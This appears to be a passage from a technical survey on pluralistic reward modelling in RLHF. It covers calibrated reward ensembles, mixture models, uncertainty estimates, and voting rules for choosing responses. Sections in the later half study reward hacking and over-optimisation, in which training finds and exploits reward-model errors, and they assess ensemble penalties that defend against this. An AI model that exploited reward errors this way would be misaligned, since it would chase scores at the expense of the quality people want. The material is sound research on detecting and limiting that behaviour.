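Many mixtures can have the same shares. Without a starting distribution, nothing determines which of them the method will find, and its creators accept any calibrated ensemble. Two developers could therefore match the same shares with ensembles that give different estimates of how many people would rank a given response first.

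An inversion from only eight samples would be unreliable, but training fits each of these networks to the data. Using few networks also takes less compute, and the researchers worry that tailoring a model too closely to each user would create echo chambers.

Calibration, like inversion, depends only on the order of the scores. The size of the gaps between scores matters later, when a developer trains a language model on each reward, because a reward with tiny gaps will barely change the model. The researchers acknowledge that their definition fits best when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small, so that each language model nearly always writes what its reward prefers.

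### How many reward functions it takes

Suppose raters have compared $m$ responses to one prompt and we know every preference share exactly. By Carathéodory's theorem, some ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions matches all the shares. For nine responses, 37 reward functions are always enough.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that no algorithm can find that ensemble quickly for large $m$, unless P = NP. An algorithm that found calibrated ensembles could also be used to test whether a set of shares is feasible. A fast feasibility test would in turn give a fast way to find the single ranking that best fits a set of comparisons, which is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier.

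This difficulty does not arise when each prompt has only two responses. With four votes per pair, four equally weighted functions could match every observed share. For example, if three raters chose A, three functions would score A higher. The hard part is then predicting the shares for responses nobody has rated.

An approximate match needs surprisingly few functions. Imagine drawing $k$ raters at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. The ensemble is then a poll of $k$ people. If the true share for a pair is $p$, the poll's expected squared error is

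$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The same limit applies to the error averaged over all pairs, so at least one choice of $k$ raters must meet it. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions, regardless of the number of raters, prompts or responses. Twenty-five functions are enough for an error of 0.01, and eight are enough for 0.031, which corresponds to a typical miss of 18 percentage points. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists. Developers can't build one by sampling the raters' true reward functions, because those functions are unknown.

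The researchers also prove that an ensemble calibrated on enough training data will be calibrated on new data. For eight linear rewards on 4,096 features, however, their formula would require more than ten billion comparisons to guarantee that the error on new data is within 0.1 of the error in training.

### Removing outlier rewards

An ensemble could match the shares and still contain a reward function that most people would find objectionable. To find such functions, the researchers define a *disagreement score*, the chance that a reward function and a random rater prefer different responses in a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest possible score plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\beta \ge 2$.

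They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and that a developer can remove them and keep the error below

$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2$$

The procedure ranks the functions by how far they depart from the ensemble's predictions, drops the most distant ones, and rescales the weights of the rest. It needs no new data from raters.

Suppose raters nearly always agree, so the best single reward function contradicts them only 5% of the time, and the ensemble's typical error is one point. With $\beta = 11$, reward functions that contradict raters more than 67% of the time have at most 10% of the weight. Removing them raises the typical error to at most 11 points.

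The theorem is much weaker when raters are divided. In the MultiPref data, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so even the best single reward has a disagreement score of at least 37%. If $\beta$ is above 2.7, no function can count as an outlier, because it would need a score of more than 100%. If $\beta$ is lower, the theorem does not rule out outliers holding more than half the weight.

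A high disagreement score also doesn't mean that a reward function is harmful. The function might represent a minority with consistent but unusual tastes, and removing it would then have the same drawback as dropping a rater like Cleo for disagreeing with the other diners.

### Training one reward at a time

Searching for all the networks and weights at once would take too much computation, so the researchers add one network at a time.

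1. Train a reward network so that $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ is close to the observed share for each pair.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share. The difference is the *residual*.
3. Train another network, from the same starting point, to fit the residuals.
4. Reset all the weights to minimize the squared error on the training data, and return to step 2.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. The first network scores A higher, so the ensemble predicts 100% and the residual is −0.3. This pushes the second network towards B. If this were the only pair, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then match the share exactly. But the same weights apply to every pair, so two networks can predict only four different shares, while eight can predict up to 256.

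Step 3 needs care in implementation because the paper fits $\sigma$ of the score gap directly to the residual. If the ensemble already predicts a unanimous pair correctly, the residual is 0, and fitting $\sigma$ to 0 trains the new network to score whichever response comes second higher. Training on each pair in both orders fixes this, because the effective target is then 0.5 plus the residual, so a residual of 0 trains the network to score both responses equally.

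### What the experiments compare

The researchers trained ensembles of eight rewards, starting from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and measured their error on held-out prompts. They compared this error with the lowest that any single reward could theoretically achieve if it predicts 100% for its favourite response and 0% for the other. Such a reward does best by always picking the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of $(1-p)^2$ for a pair, where $p$ is the majority's share.

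On all four data sets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a smaller error than this limit, and the gains tapered off at about six rewards. The test put the ensembles at a disadvantage in one respect, because the limit uses the held-out votes to find each majority, which no real reward model could do.

In another respect the limit is very easy to beat. Consider a model that predicts 50% for every pair, which has a squared error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The difference between the two errors is

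$$(1-p)^2 - \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{4} - p$$

Whenever the majority's average share is below 75%, always predicting 50% beats the best possible single reward. The table applies this formula to the average shares reported for each full data set.

| Data set | Voters | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Advantage of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
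| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

An ensemble can predict 50% everywhere by giving equal weight to any reward function and its exact opposite. On MultiPref, two such functions would comfortably beat the limit without capturing any information about the raters. The Reddit result, on summaries of forum posts, is more informative. But even there, a single reward function that assigned 80% probability to the higher-scoring summary in every pair would beat one that assigned it 100%, without identifying which pairs divide people.

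Random variation in the votes also keeps the measured error above zero. If a pair truly splits 50-50 and four people vote, the observed share often differs from 50%, which adds an average of 0.0625 to the squared error even for a perfect ensemble.

To check that the rewards within an ensemble differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings varied, though least in the Reddit ensemble. In hand-picked examples, the top choices differed mostly in tone, length and emphasis. For a question about the most difficult sport, two of the first five rewards chose the same answer. Training pushes each new network away from the earlier ones, so some variety is expected and isn't evidence that the rewards correspond to real groups of people.

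### Whether Bradley-Terry would match the shares

A Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities, which can fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If a prompt has two responses and 70% of raters prefer A, scoring A about 0.85 higher reproduces that share. Because HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, one reward function could in principle match every share in the dataset except those for unanimous pairs, which would need an infinite score gap.

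The first step of the ensemble algorithm already trains a model of this kind, using squared error instead of the usual loss. The calibration measure then rounds the model's probabilities to 0 or 1. Without the rounding, the model would have been a much stronger baseline with no extra work.

Ensembles have an advantage when a prompt has three or more responses whose shares don't fit one scale. The table gives the average squared error for two earlier soup examples and for a single pair.

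| Preference shares | Best single reward, predicting 0 or 1 | Bradley-Terry probabilities | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 70% | 0.09 | 0 | 0, with two rewards |
| Lentil over chicken 55%, lentil over fish 55%, chicken over fish 80% | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0, with three rewards |
| Condorcet cycle, two thirds on each pair | 0.222 | 0.028 | 0, with three rewards |

Most of the ensemble's apparent advantage comes from the rounding. PersonalLLM would be the best of the four data sets for testing the rest of that advantage, although its voters are reward models. It has 28 pairs for each training prompt, enough to compare each of eight responses with every other.

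*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a single reward's excess loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the network's internal features fail to distinguish responses that raters treat differently. *Agreement cost* arises when no single score fits the preference shares as represented by those features. More detailed features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because they expose preference cycles that cruder features hide.

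In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss when the features had an intermediate level of detail. Limited data or the way they trained the rewards probably explains this. With unlimited data, the best reward on detailed features could not do worse than the best on crude ones, since it need not use the extra detail. An ensemble built on the same features could remove the agreement cost but not the embedding loss. With only two responses per prompt, preferences cannot form cycles, so there is no agreement cost to remove.

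In practice, Bradley-Terry models represent disagreement much less accurately than the formula allows. Zhang and colleagues trained one on all the individual labels in MultiPref and tested it on 500 new pairs. The model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of only 67% when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 58% when most raters had reported a tie. Its predictions for divided pairs resembled those for pairs on which raters agreed. The model could have matched the shares of labels in its training data, but it had not learned to predict from the text which new pairs people would disagree on.

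Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on every rater's label. Like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, these models output a distribution. Given one random pair of responses that divided raters and one that raters agreed on, they were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify the divided pair. This is good evidence that a response's text contains information about disagreement that a single score doesn't capture. But the measure covers only whether raters disagree, so a model could do well on it while predicting the wrong share of raters who prefer each response.

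Calibration can also mean that, on questions with a correct answer, a model's probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examines the probabilities of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench2, which covers subjects such as mathematics and factual accuracy. Calibration in this sense does not show whether a model can predict how a divided group will vote.

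### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

A mixture model assumes that raters belong to a few unseen groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the size of the groups depend on the prompt:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the weight of group $k$ for prompt $x$. The groups correspond to inversion's samples, except that their members also make random errors. A small network called a router sets the weights. It is trained jointly with the $K$ rewards on ordinary data with one label per pair, and an extra loss term discourages giving most of the weight to any one group.

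Shen and colleagues prove that when groups differ, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of flexibility can remove. Suppose two equally large groups prefer A with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Half of the anonymous labels favour A, so a single model predicts 50% and has an average loss of 0.69. A model given each rater's group could reduce the loss to 0.33, but a mixture model without that information also predicts 50% and has the same loss as the single model.

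A mixture's advantage therefore depends on learning something about the user. In a second stage, Shen and colleagues give the router 50 examples for each of several attributes, such as clarity or humour, along with a description of what the user wants. The router learns to give more weight to the rewards that predict the choices in these examples well. The table shows how often the models picked the preferred response, averaged over the attributes. RPR is a data set in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion, and preference-700K is a large collection pooled from several sources.

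| Training data | Test data | Single Bradley-Terry | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

MiCRo's largest gain over a single reward model, 16 points, came with training data that the researchers built to contain conflicts. They turned each attribute's ratings into separate comparisons and left out the pairs on which all the attributes agreed. A single reward model trained on this data did worse than guessing on some attributes, including scientific rigour, where it was right 33% of the time. When the researchers trained the single model on the large pooled collection instead, MiCRo's lead shrank to about one point.

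MiCRo received descriptions of what users wanted and the single reward model did not, so part of its lead may come from the extra information. A mixture with fixed weights was slightly worse than a single reward model in two of the four rows. The "groups" in these tests are attributes of a response, not sets of people. Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy, not how well the model predicts preference shares.

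### Using inversion's own algorithms

No published reward model appears to use IPF or PARFUM. The closest equivalent is the step of the ensemble algorithm that resets the weights, which serves the same purpose as IPF but minimizes squared error.

IPF would be a poor substitute in that step. Unanimous pairs are common when each pair has only three or four votes, and fitting them would soon reduce every network's weight to zero. Thousands of shares would also conflict with only eight networks to match them. PARFUM could find a compromise between the conflicting shares, but only within the range of opinions those eight networks represent.

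The starting distribution is more useful to borrow. A developer could train a few hundred small reward heads on one shared network, start with equal weights, and look for the weights closest to equal that still predict held-out shares well. The random heads would still influence the result, but the rule for choosing between equally good fits would be explicit. Retraining the ensemble with different random heads would show which predictions depend on which heads were drawn.

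## Measuring a reward model's estimation error

A reward model that represents disagreement among raters still has estimation error, because its training data may contain too few comparisons of the right kind.

### Scores for responses nobody has compared

The simulated and large-sample intervals described earlier apply to a fixed list of items. As Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, a reward model instead estimates a function of the prompt and the response, while the language model keeps generating new responses. Most of the responses the reward model scores have never appeared in any comparison.

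We have to estimate the uncertainty in new responses' scores from what those responses share with the training data. Suppose the network's last layer computes the score as $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that the network extracts from the text and $\theta$ is a list of weights. Comparisons provide information about $\theta$ only through differences between the two responses' features. If the training pairs often differ in length but seldom in humour, the weight on length might have a standard error of 0.1 and the weight on humour a standard error of 1. The gap in scores would then have a standard error of 0.2 for two new responses that differ only by two units of length, and 2 for two that differ only by two units of humour.

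Large-sample formulas for these standard errors can fail when there are few answers. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, discuss the case where some combination of weights predicts every answer perfectly, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. An analyst can add a penalty to keep the weights finite, but their size in that direction then depends mainly on the penalty. Li and Xu derive a threshold for the number of answers, based on the questions asked, above which a finite estimate very probably exists.

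### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

The most common way to estimate the error is to train several reward models and measure the standard deviation of their scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. But variation in raw scores can exaggerate the error, because each model's scores have an arbitrary zero. *RewardUQ* recommends a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook it.

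Models that differ only in their random seed show how much the scores depend on the training run. Resampling the data for each model also shows how much the scores depend on which comparisons the developer collected. To save computation, developers often train several small output layers on one frozen language model, or several sets of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Another method, dropout, switches off random features each time the model scores a response.

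Variance estimates from small ensembles are imprecise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The developer freezes everything except $\theta$, starts with a normal prior on it, and updates the prior with the comparisons. The standard deviation of a response's score is then approximately

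$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

where $z_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The version in *RewardUQ* saves computation by replacing every $p_i(1-p_i)$ with 1. Its $u$ therefore depends on which pairs the raters saw but not on how they answered.

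*RewardUQ* compared four methods (ensembles of output layers, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian layer) on three training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of output layers on one data set. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the network did much better starting from an existing reward model than from a general language model, where they did worse than the other two.

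All four methods produced bounds on the preference share that were wrong by less than one percentage point on average. That measure counts only how far a bound falls on the wrong side of the observed share, so an interval from 0 to 100% would have zero error. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures how often a method is both confident and right, and treats a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. This can understate an ensemble's confidence, because the intervals may overlap even if every member scores A one point above B, when the scores for each response vary between members. Measuring the spread of the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

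### Intervals when some raters are more consistent

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, developed large-sample intervals for raters who differ in one respect. Everyone shares the same reward, but some follow it more closely than others:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, v) = \sigma\big(k(v)\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)$$

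Here $v$ describes the rater, for instance by age and education, and the paper calls $k(v)$ the rater's rationality. When A leads by one point, a rater with $k = 2$ chooses it 88% of the time and a rater with $k = 0.5$ chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with a negative $k$ tends to choose the worse response. This model, like the rater-quality model of Aczel and colleagues, treats consistent but unusual tastes as a defect.

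A homogeneous model, which sets $k = 1$ for everyone, can get the spacing of the scores wrong. If half the raters have $k = 2$ and half have $k = 0.5$, true gaps of 1 and 3 produce preference shares of 75% and 91%. From those shares, the homogeneous model would estimate gaps of 1.1 and 2.3.

Liu, Lu and Sun fit the reward weights $\theta$ and the rationality weights $\gamma$ by alternating between them. Their 95% interval for the reward is

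$$\hat r(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S\,\phi}{n}}, \qquad S = \big(I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma} I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1} I_{\gamma\theta}\big)^{-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and each $I$ is a block of the information matrix, which measures how much the answers reveal about the weights. The subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate rationality as well. The paper describes this term as widening the interval compared with a homogeneous model. More precisely, the interval is wider than it would be if rationality were known. It could still be narrower than a homogeneous model's, because raters with a high $k$ give more informative answers.

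The interval measures only the estimation error in the one reward that everyone is assumed to share.

In simulations with three reward weights and two rationality weights, Liu, Lu and Sun checked how often the intervals contained the true reward at four test points.

| Simulated comparisons | Intervals containing the true reward | Average width at the widest test point |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92–94% | 1.69 |
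| 400 | 92% | 1.13 |
| 600 | 95% | 0.92 |

The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so these results confirm the mathematics but do not test the assumptions. The real data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' responses. Liu, Lu and Sun turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, used 80% of them for training and fitted a reward with 2,048 features. That gave them about 16 training comparisons per weight, compared with 40 in the smallest simulation, where coverage was already slightly too low.

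The PRISM comparisons are also not independent, since each person contributed many. The estimated rationality of people aged 55 to 64 was 0.283 above the baseline group's, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. That interval is far too narrow, because age varies only between the 1,500 people, not between one person's comparisons. The difference may also mean that this age group's tastes are closer to the shared reward.

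To compare two responses, the paper adds the variances of their scores, on the grounds that two different chatbots wrote them independently. But both scores use the same estimated $\theta$, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance formula uses the difference between the responses' features in place of $\phi$. This would give a much narrower interval for the difference in scores when the responses have similar features. When Liu, Lu and Sun compared two chatbots on 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the interval included zero, one chatbot had only six more wins than losses.

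### How optimisation exploits errors

*Over-optimisation* means training on a reward for so long that the responses get worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent, even as their scores keep rising. This can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average, because a wider search for high scores finds larger errors. Suppose many responses are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among ten responses is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest among 1,000 by 3.2. Training also shifts the language model towards kinds of response that were rare in the comparisons, where errors tend to be larger.

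Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using smaller models as judges and a larger one as the reference. With one judge, the reference's Elo rating of the writer peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same stage, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge was rated 542. Accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted which judge would train the better writer. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often, but judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings. The reference is also a trained model, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

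### Penalising uncertain scores

If errors are largest where the reward model is uncertain, lowering uncertain scores should make those errors harder to exploit. The table shows the results of applying three rules to two responses, each scored by five reward models.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
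| B | 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.45 |

The mean favours B, and the two cautious rules favour A. Hahami and colleagues trace all three rules to 2023 experiments by Thomas Coste and colleagues, which found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, for choosing the best of several responses and for reinforcement learning. But the members of their ensembles shared errors, and all of them gave high scores to some kinds of bad response. Ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward training.

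Hahami and colleagues derive the rules from one formula. If an adversary can make the scores worse but pays a price $\tau$ for departing from the ensemble's distribution, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big)$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the members' scores. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version for small ensembles, but it can go badly wrong. With $\tau = 0.1$, the full formula gives B a score of −0.84 and the normal version gives −18.9, far below what any member gave it. They also set $\tau$ equal to the price of drifting from the starting language model, which they acknowledge is only for simplicity. Without the adversary, their Bayesian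 calculation raises uncertain scores instead of lowering them, so the penalty is a precaution that the developer chooses.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to direct preference optimization, using an ensemble trained on different parts of the data.

### Tests of the penalties

Banerjee and colleagues penalise drift from the starting model more heavily for responses with uncertain scores. In a simulated choice among three options, the worst option had the noisiest score. Optimising the noisy scores directly gave a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and allowing for the variance reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation assumes that the variances are known and the errors independent.

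They then trained 80 language models with the variance-based penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, for each of several combinations of language model and reward. Results varied less from run to run with the variance-based penalty, but that could be because the models changed less. In some runs, a language model supplied a range of scores for each response, on a scale of up to 100 points. A range of 20 points has a variance of 33, so by the paper's formula the penalty would be 33 times as strong as the ordinary one. The prompt also asked for a wider range when people were likely to disagree, so this "uncertainty" was mostly rater disagreement.

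Liu, Lu and Sun tested their intervals by choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. A separate reward model then evaluated the chosen responses.

| Responses to choose from | Highest score | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better in all five rows, and in 12 of 15 further comparisons that combined it with other safeguards. These gains are only about 1% to 2%, and the paper gives no error bars. Both methods lost about 50 points between 40 and 128 responses, as expected from over-optimisation. The lower bound gave slightly better results throughout but did not slow the decline.

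Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a penalty may achieve little. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. With $J$ members, the error of their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

while the spread among members depends only on $u_j$. Adding members averages out the independent errors but leaves the shared error untouched. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, because a response that is truly better and one that every member overrates by the same amount get identical scores. In one of their tests, averaging four real judges reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would.

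They also had five judges choose among a small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. The model answered 44 of the problems correctly at least once.

| Selection rule | Problems with a correct attempt chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of five judges | 12 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 |

Averaging beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The penalty beat the mean by one problem, which is well within chance. With so few correct attempts, the test could have missed a modest benefit from the penalty, but the evidence so far supports averaging more than penalising.

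### Disagreement among models and among raters

Readers can easily mistake the spread across ensemble members for disagreement among raters. Suppose an ensemble's predictions vary exactly as much as a Bayesian posterior that starts from a uniform prior over preference shares. The table shows this ensemble's predictions for three pairs of responses.

| Labels | Standard deviation of the score gap | Standard deviation of the predicted share | Predicted chance that two raters disagree |
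|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 prefer A | 0.06 | 1.6 points | 50% |
| 4 of 4 prefer A | 1.37 | 14 points | 24% |
| 100 of 100 prefer A | 1.29 | 1 point | 2% |

The members nearly all agree about the first pair, although the raters are evenly split. A penalty on the members' spread would therefore barely affect the most divisive pair. The members differ widely about the second pair, although every rater chose A. The third pair shows why a developer should look at the spread in predicted shares rather than in score gaps. A hundred unanimous labels leave little uncertainty about the share but a lot about the score gap, because any large gap is consistent with them.

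The ensemble's own predictions allow a first estimate of how much of the uncertainty is of each kind. If member $k$ predicts that a share $p_k$ of raters prefer A, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{variation among labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Estimation error makes up 0.1% of the total for the first pair and 14% for the second. This split is accurate only if the members' probabilities are, and Bradley-Terry models often predict similar shares for pairs that divide raters and pairs that don't. The first term also combines disagreement between raters with noise in each rater's own judgments.

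New labels give a better test. The developer can show some of the pairs to several new raters, ask a few of them again later, and retrain the ensemble on their answers. If the spread in predicted shares then shrinks, it came from a shortage of data. If the raters disagree with one another but each gives the same answer when asked again, the disagreement is real. If the ensemble members agreed but the new raters consistently choose the other response, the members share an error that no measure of their spread could have detected.

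## Choosing a response from a distribution of preferences

A language model has to give each user a response, so a developer who knows how preferences vary still needs a rule for choosing one. Reasonable rules can select different responses even when the developer knows the preferences exactly.

Suppose 100 raters value two responses on a shared scale from 0 to 1. Sixty of them value response A at 0.8, and the other 40 value it at 0. All 100 value response B at 0.6. A might be a witty answer full of references that many readers miss, and B a plain one.

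| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean utility | 0.48 | 0.60 | B |
| Highest low quantile (10th percentile) | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| Best for the worst-off group | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| Majority vote | 60 votes | 40 votes | A |
| Highest Borda count | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Highest Bradley-Terry score | 0.405 | 0 | A |
| Highest mean utility from probabilistic inversion | 0.533 | 0.467 | A |
| Sampling in proportion to support | 60% of the time | 40% of the time | Either |
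| Offering both | | | The user decides |

The rules that favour B use the utilities, while those that favour A use only the 60-40 split. Inversion produces utilities, but it computes them from that split and the starting distribution, so they can't show that 40 raters find A worthless.

A more cautious rule would not correct this. When inversion starts from a uniform distribution, every quantile of the distribution it recovers is higher for A than for B. The 10th percentile, for example, is 0.12 for A and 0.08 for B, so a developer who applied the low-quantile rule would still choose A. To choose B, the developer would need data on how strongly people feel, such as ratings.

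Comparisons with other responses can supply some of that information. If we add a response C that is worth 0.5 to everyone, 60 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, so Borda, Bradley-Terry (if raters compare all pairs equally often) and inversion all switch to B. A majority still prefers A to each of the other responses.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same pattern to argue against Borda. Three people rank colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Borda picks red, which the paper calls counterintuitive. But two of the five people rank blue last, and the rankings don't show how much they dislike it.

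### The case for each rule

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic defence of the mean in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates his theorem for reward models. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between risky prospects follow the axioms of expected utility, and that society's choices do too. If society also treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever every individual is, it must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

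The theorem does not determine how to put different people's utilities on one scale. If we halved the utilities of the 40 raters who dislike A, their preferences would not change, but B's mean would fall to 0.48 and the two responses would tie.

Borda avoids this problem because it uses only each rater's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater in effect contributes a response's percentile among all responses, so raters with extreme utilities get no extra weight. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and they report the common complaint that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

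Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly well-off customers. Most would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. Choosing by the mean would favour mentioning the grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

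The argument for a low quantile is that a few bad answers can do more harm than many good ones can make up for. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) makes this argument for chatbots and proposes penalising responses that some users find poor. The developer has to choose the quantile, and this can change which response is preferred. In the example, any quantile below 40% favours B and any above it favours A.

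*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) defends the worst-off rule on the grounds that a single reward can neglect a minority. It trains a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ and then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_g(y)]$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This rule gives small groups a great deal of power. If one response is worth 0.9 to 99 people and 0.29 to one person, and another is worth 0.3 to everyone, the rule picks the second when that one person counts as a group.

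Nash welfare is a compromise that multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the response that everyone values equally. They cite proofs that one comparison per rater is not enough to identify the better response by such a standard. Two comparisons per rater are enough under mild conditions if utilities are linear in known features.

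A developer with several reward functions can also, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests, train a language model on each one and, for each request, draw a model at random in proportion to its reward's weight. This keeps answers varied, which is useful for creative work. In our example, an average of 24 of the 100 users receive A and find it worthless. The average utility is 0.53, worse than always giving B.

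The paper also suggests showing users several answers, merging the answers into a consensus statement, or picking the model that best matches a user's stated preferences. If each user in our example could choose between A and B, the average utility would be 0.72, minus the effort of reading both. This is higher than any single response can achieve, but users can't each choose when the system must take one action on behalf of everyone.

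### Axioms that a single reward can break

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a fair rule should meet. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to language models. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the order of two options independent of a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen proved that a rule that accepts all preferences and respects unanimity can't also give each of two people the final say over a private choice of their own.

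Every rule that uses only rankings therefore has some defect. Rules that use utilities comparable across people can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but paired comparisons don't provide such utilities.

The least controversial axiom is *Pareto optimality*, which requires respecting unanimous preferences. Bradley-Terry satisfies it when every response has its own free score and raters compare all pairs equally often. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the axiom can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

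*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single rater and a limit on the size of the weights. The table gives an example of this kind, in which the rater cares twice as much about humour as about detail and the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Detail | Humour | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
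|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
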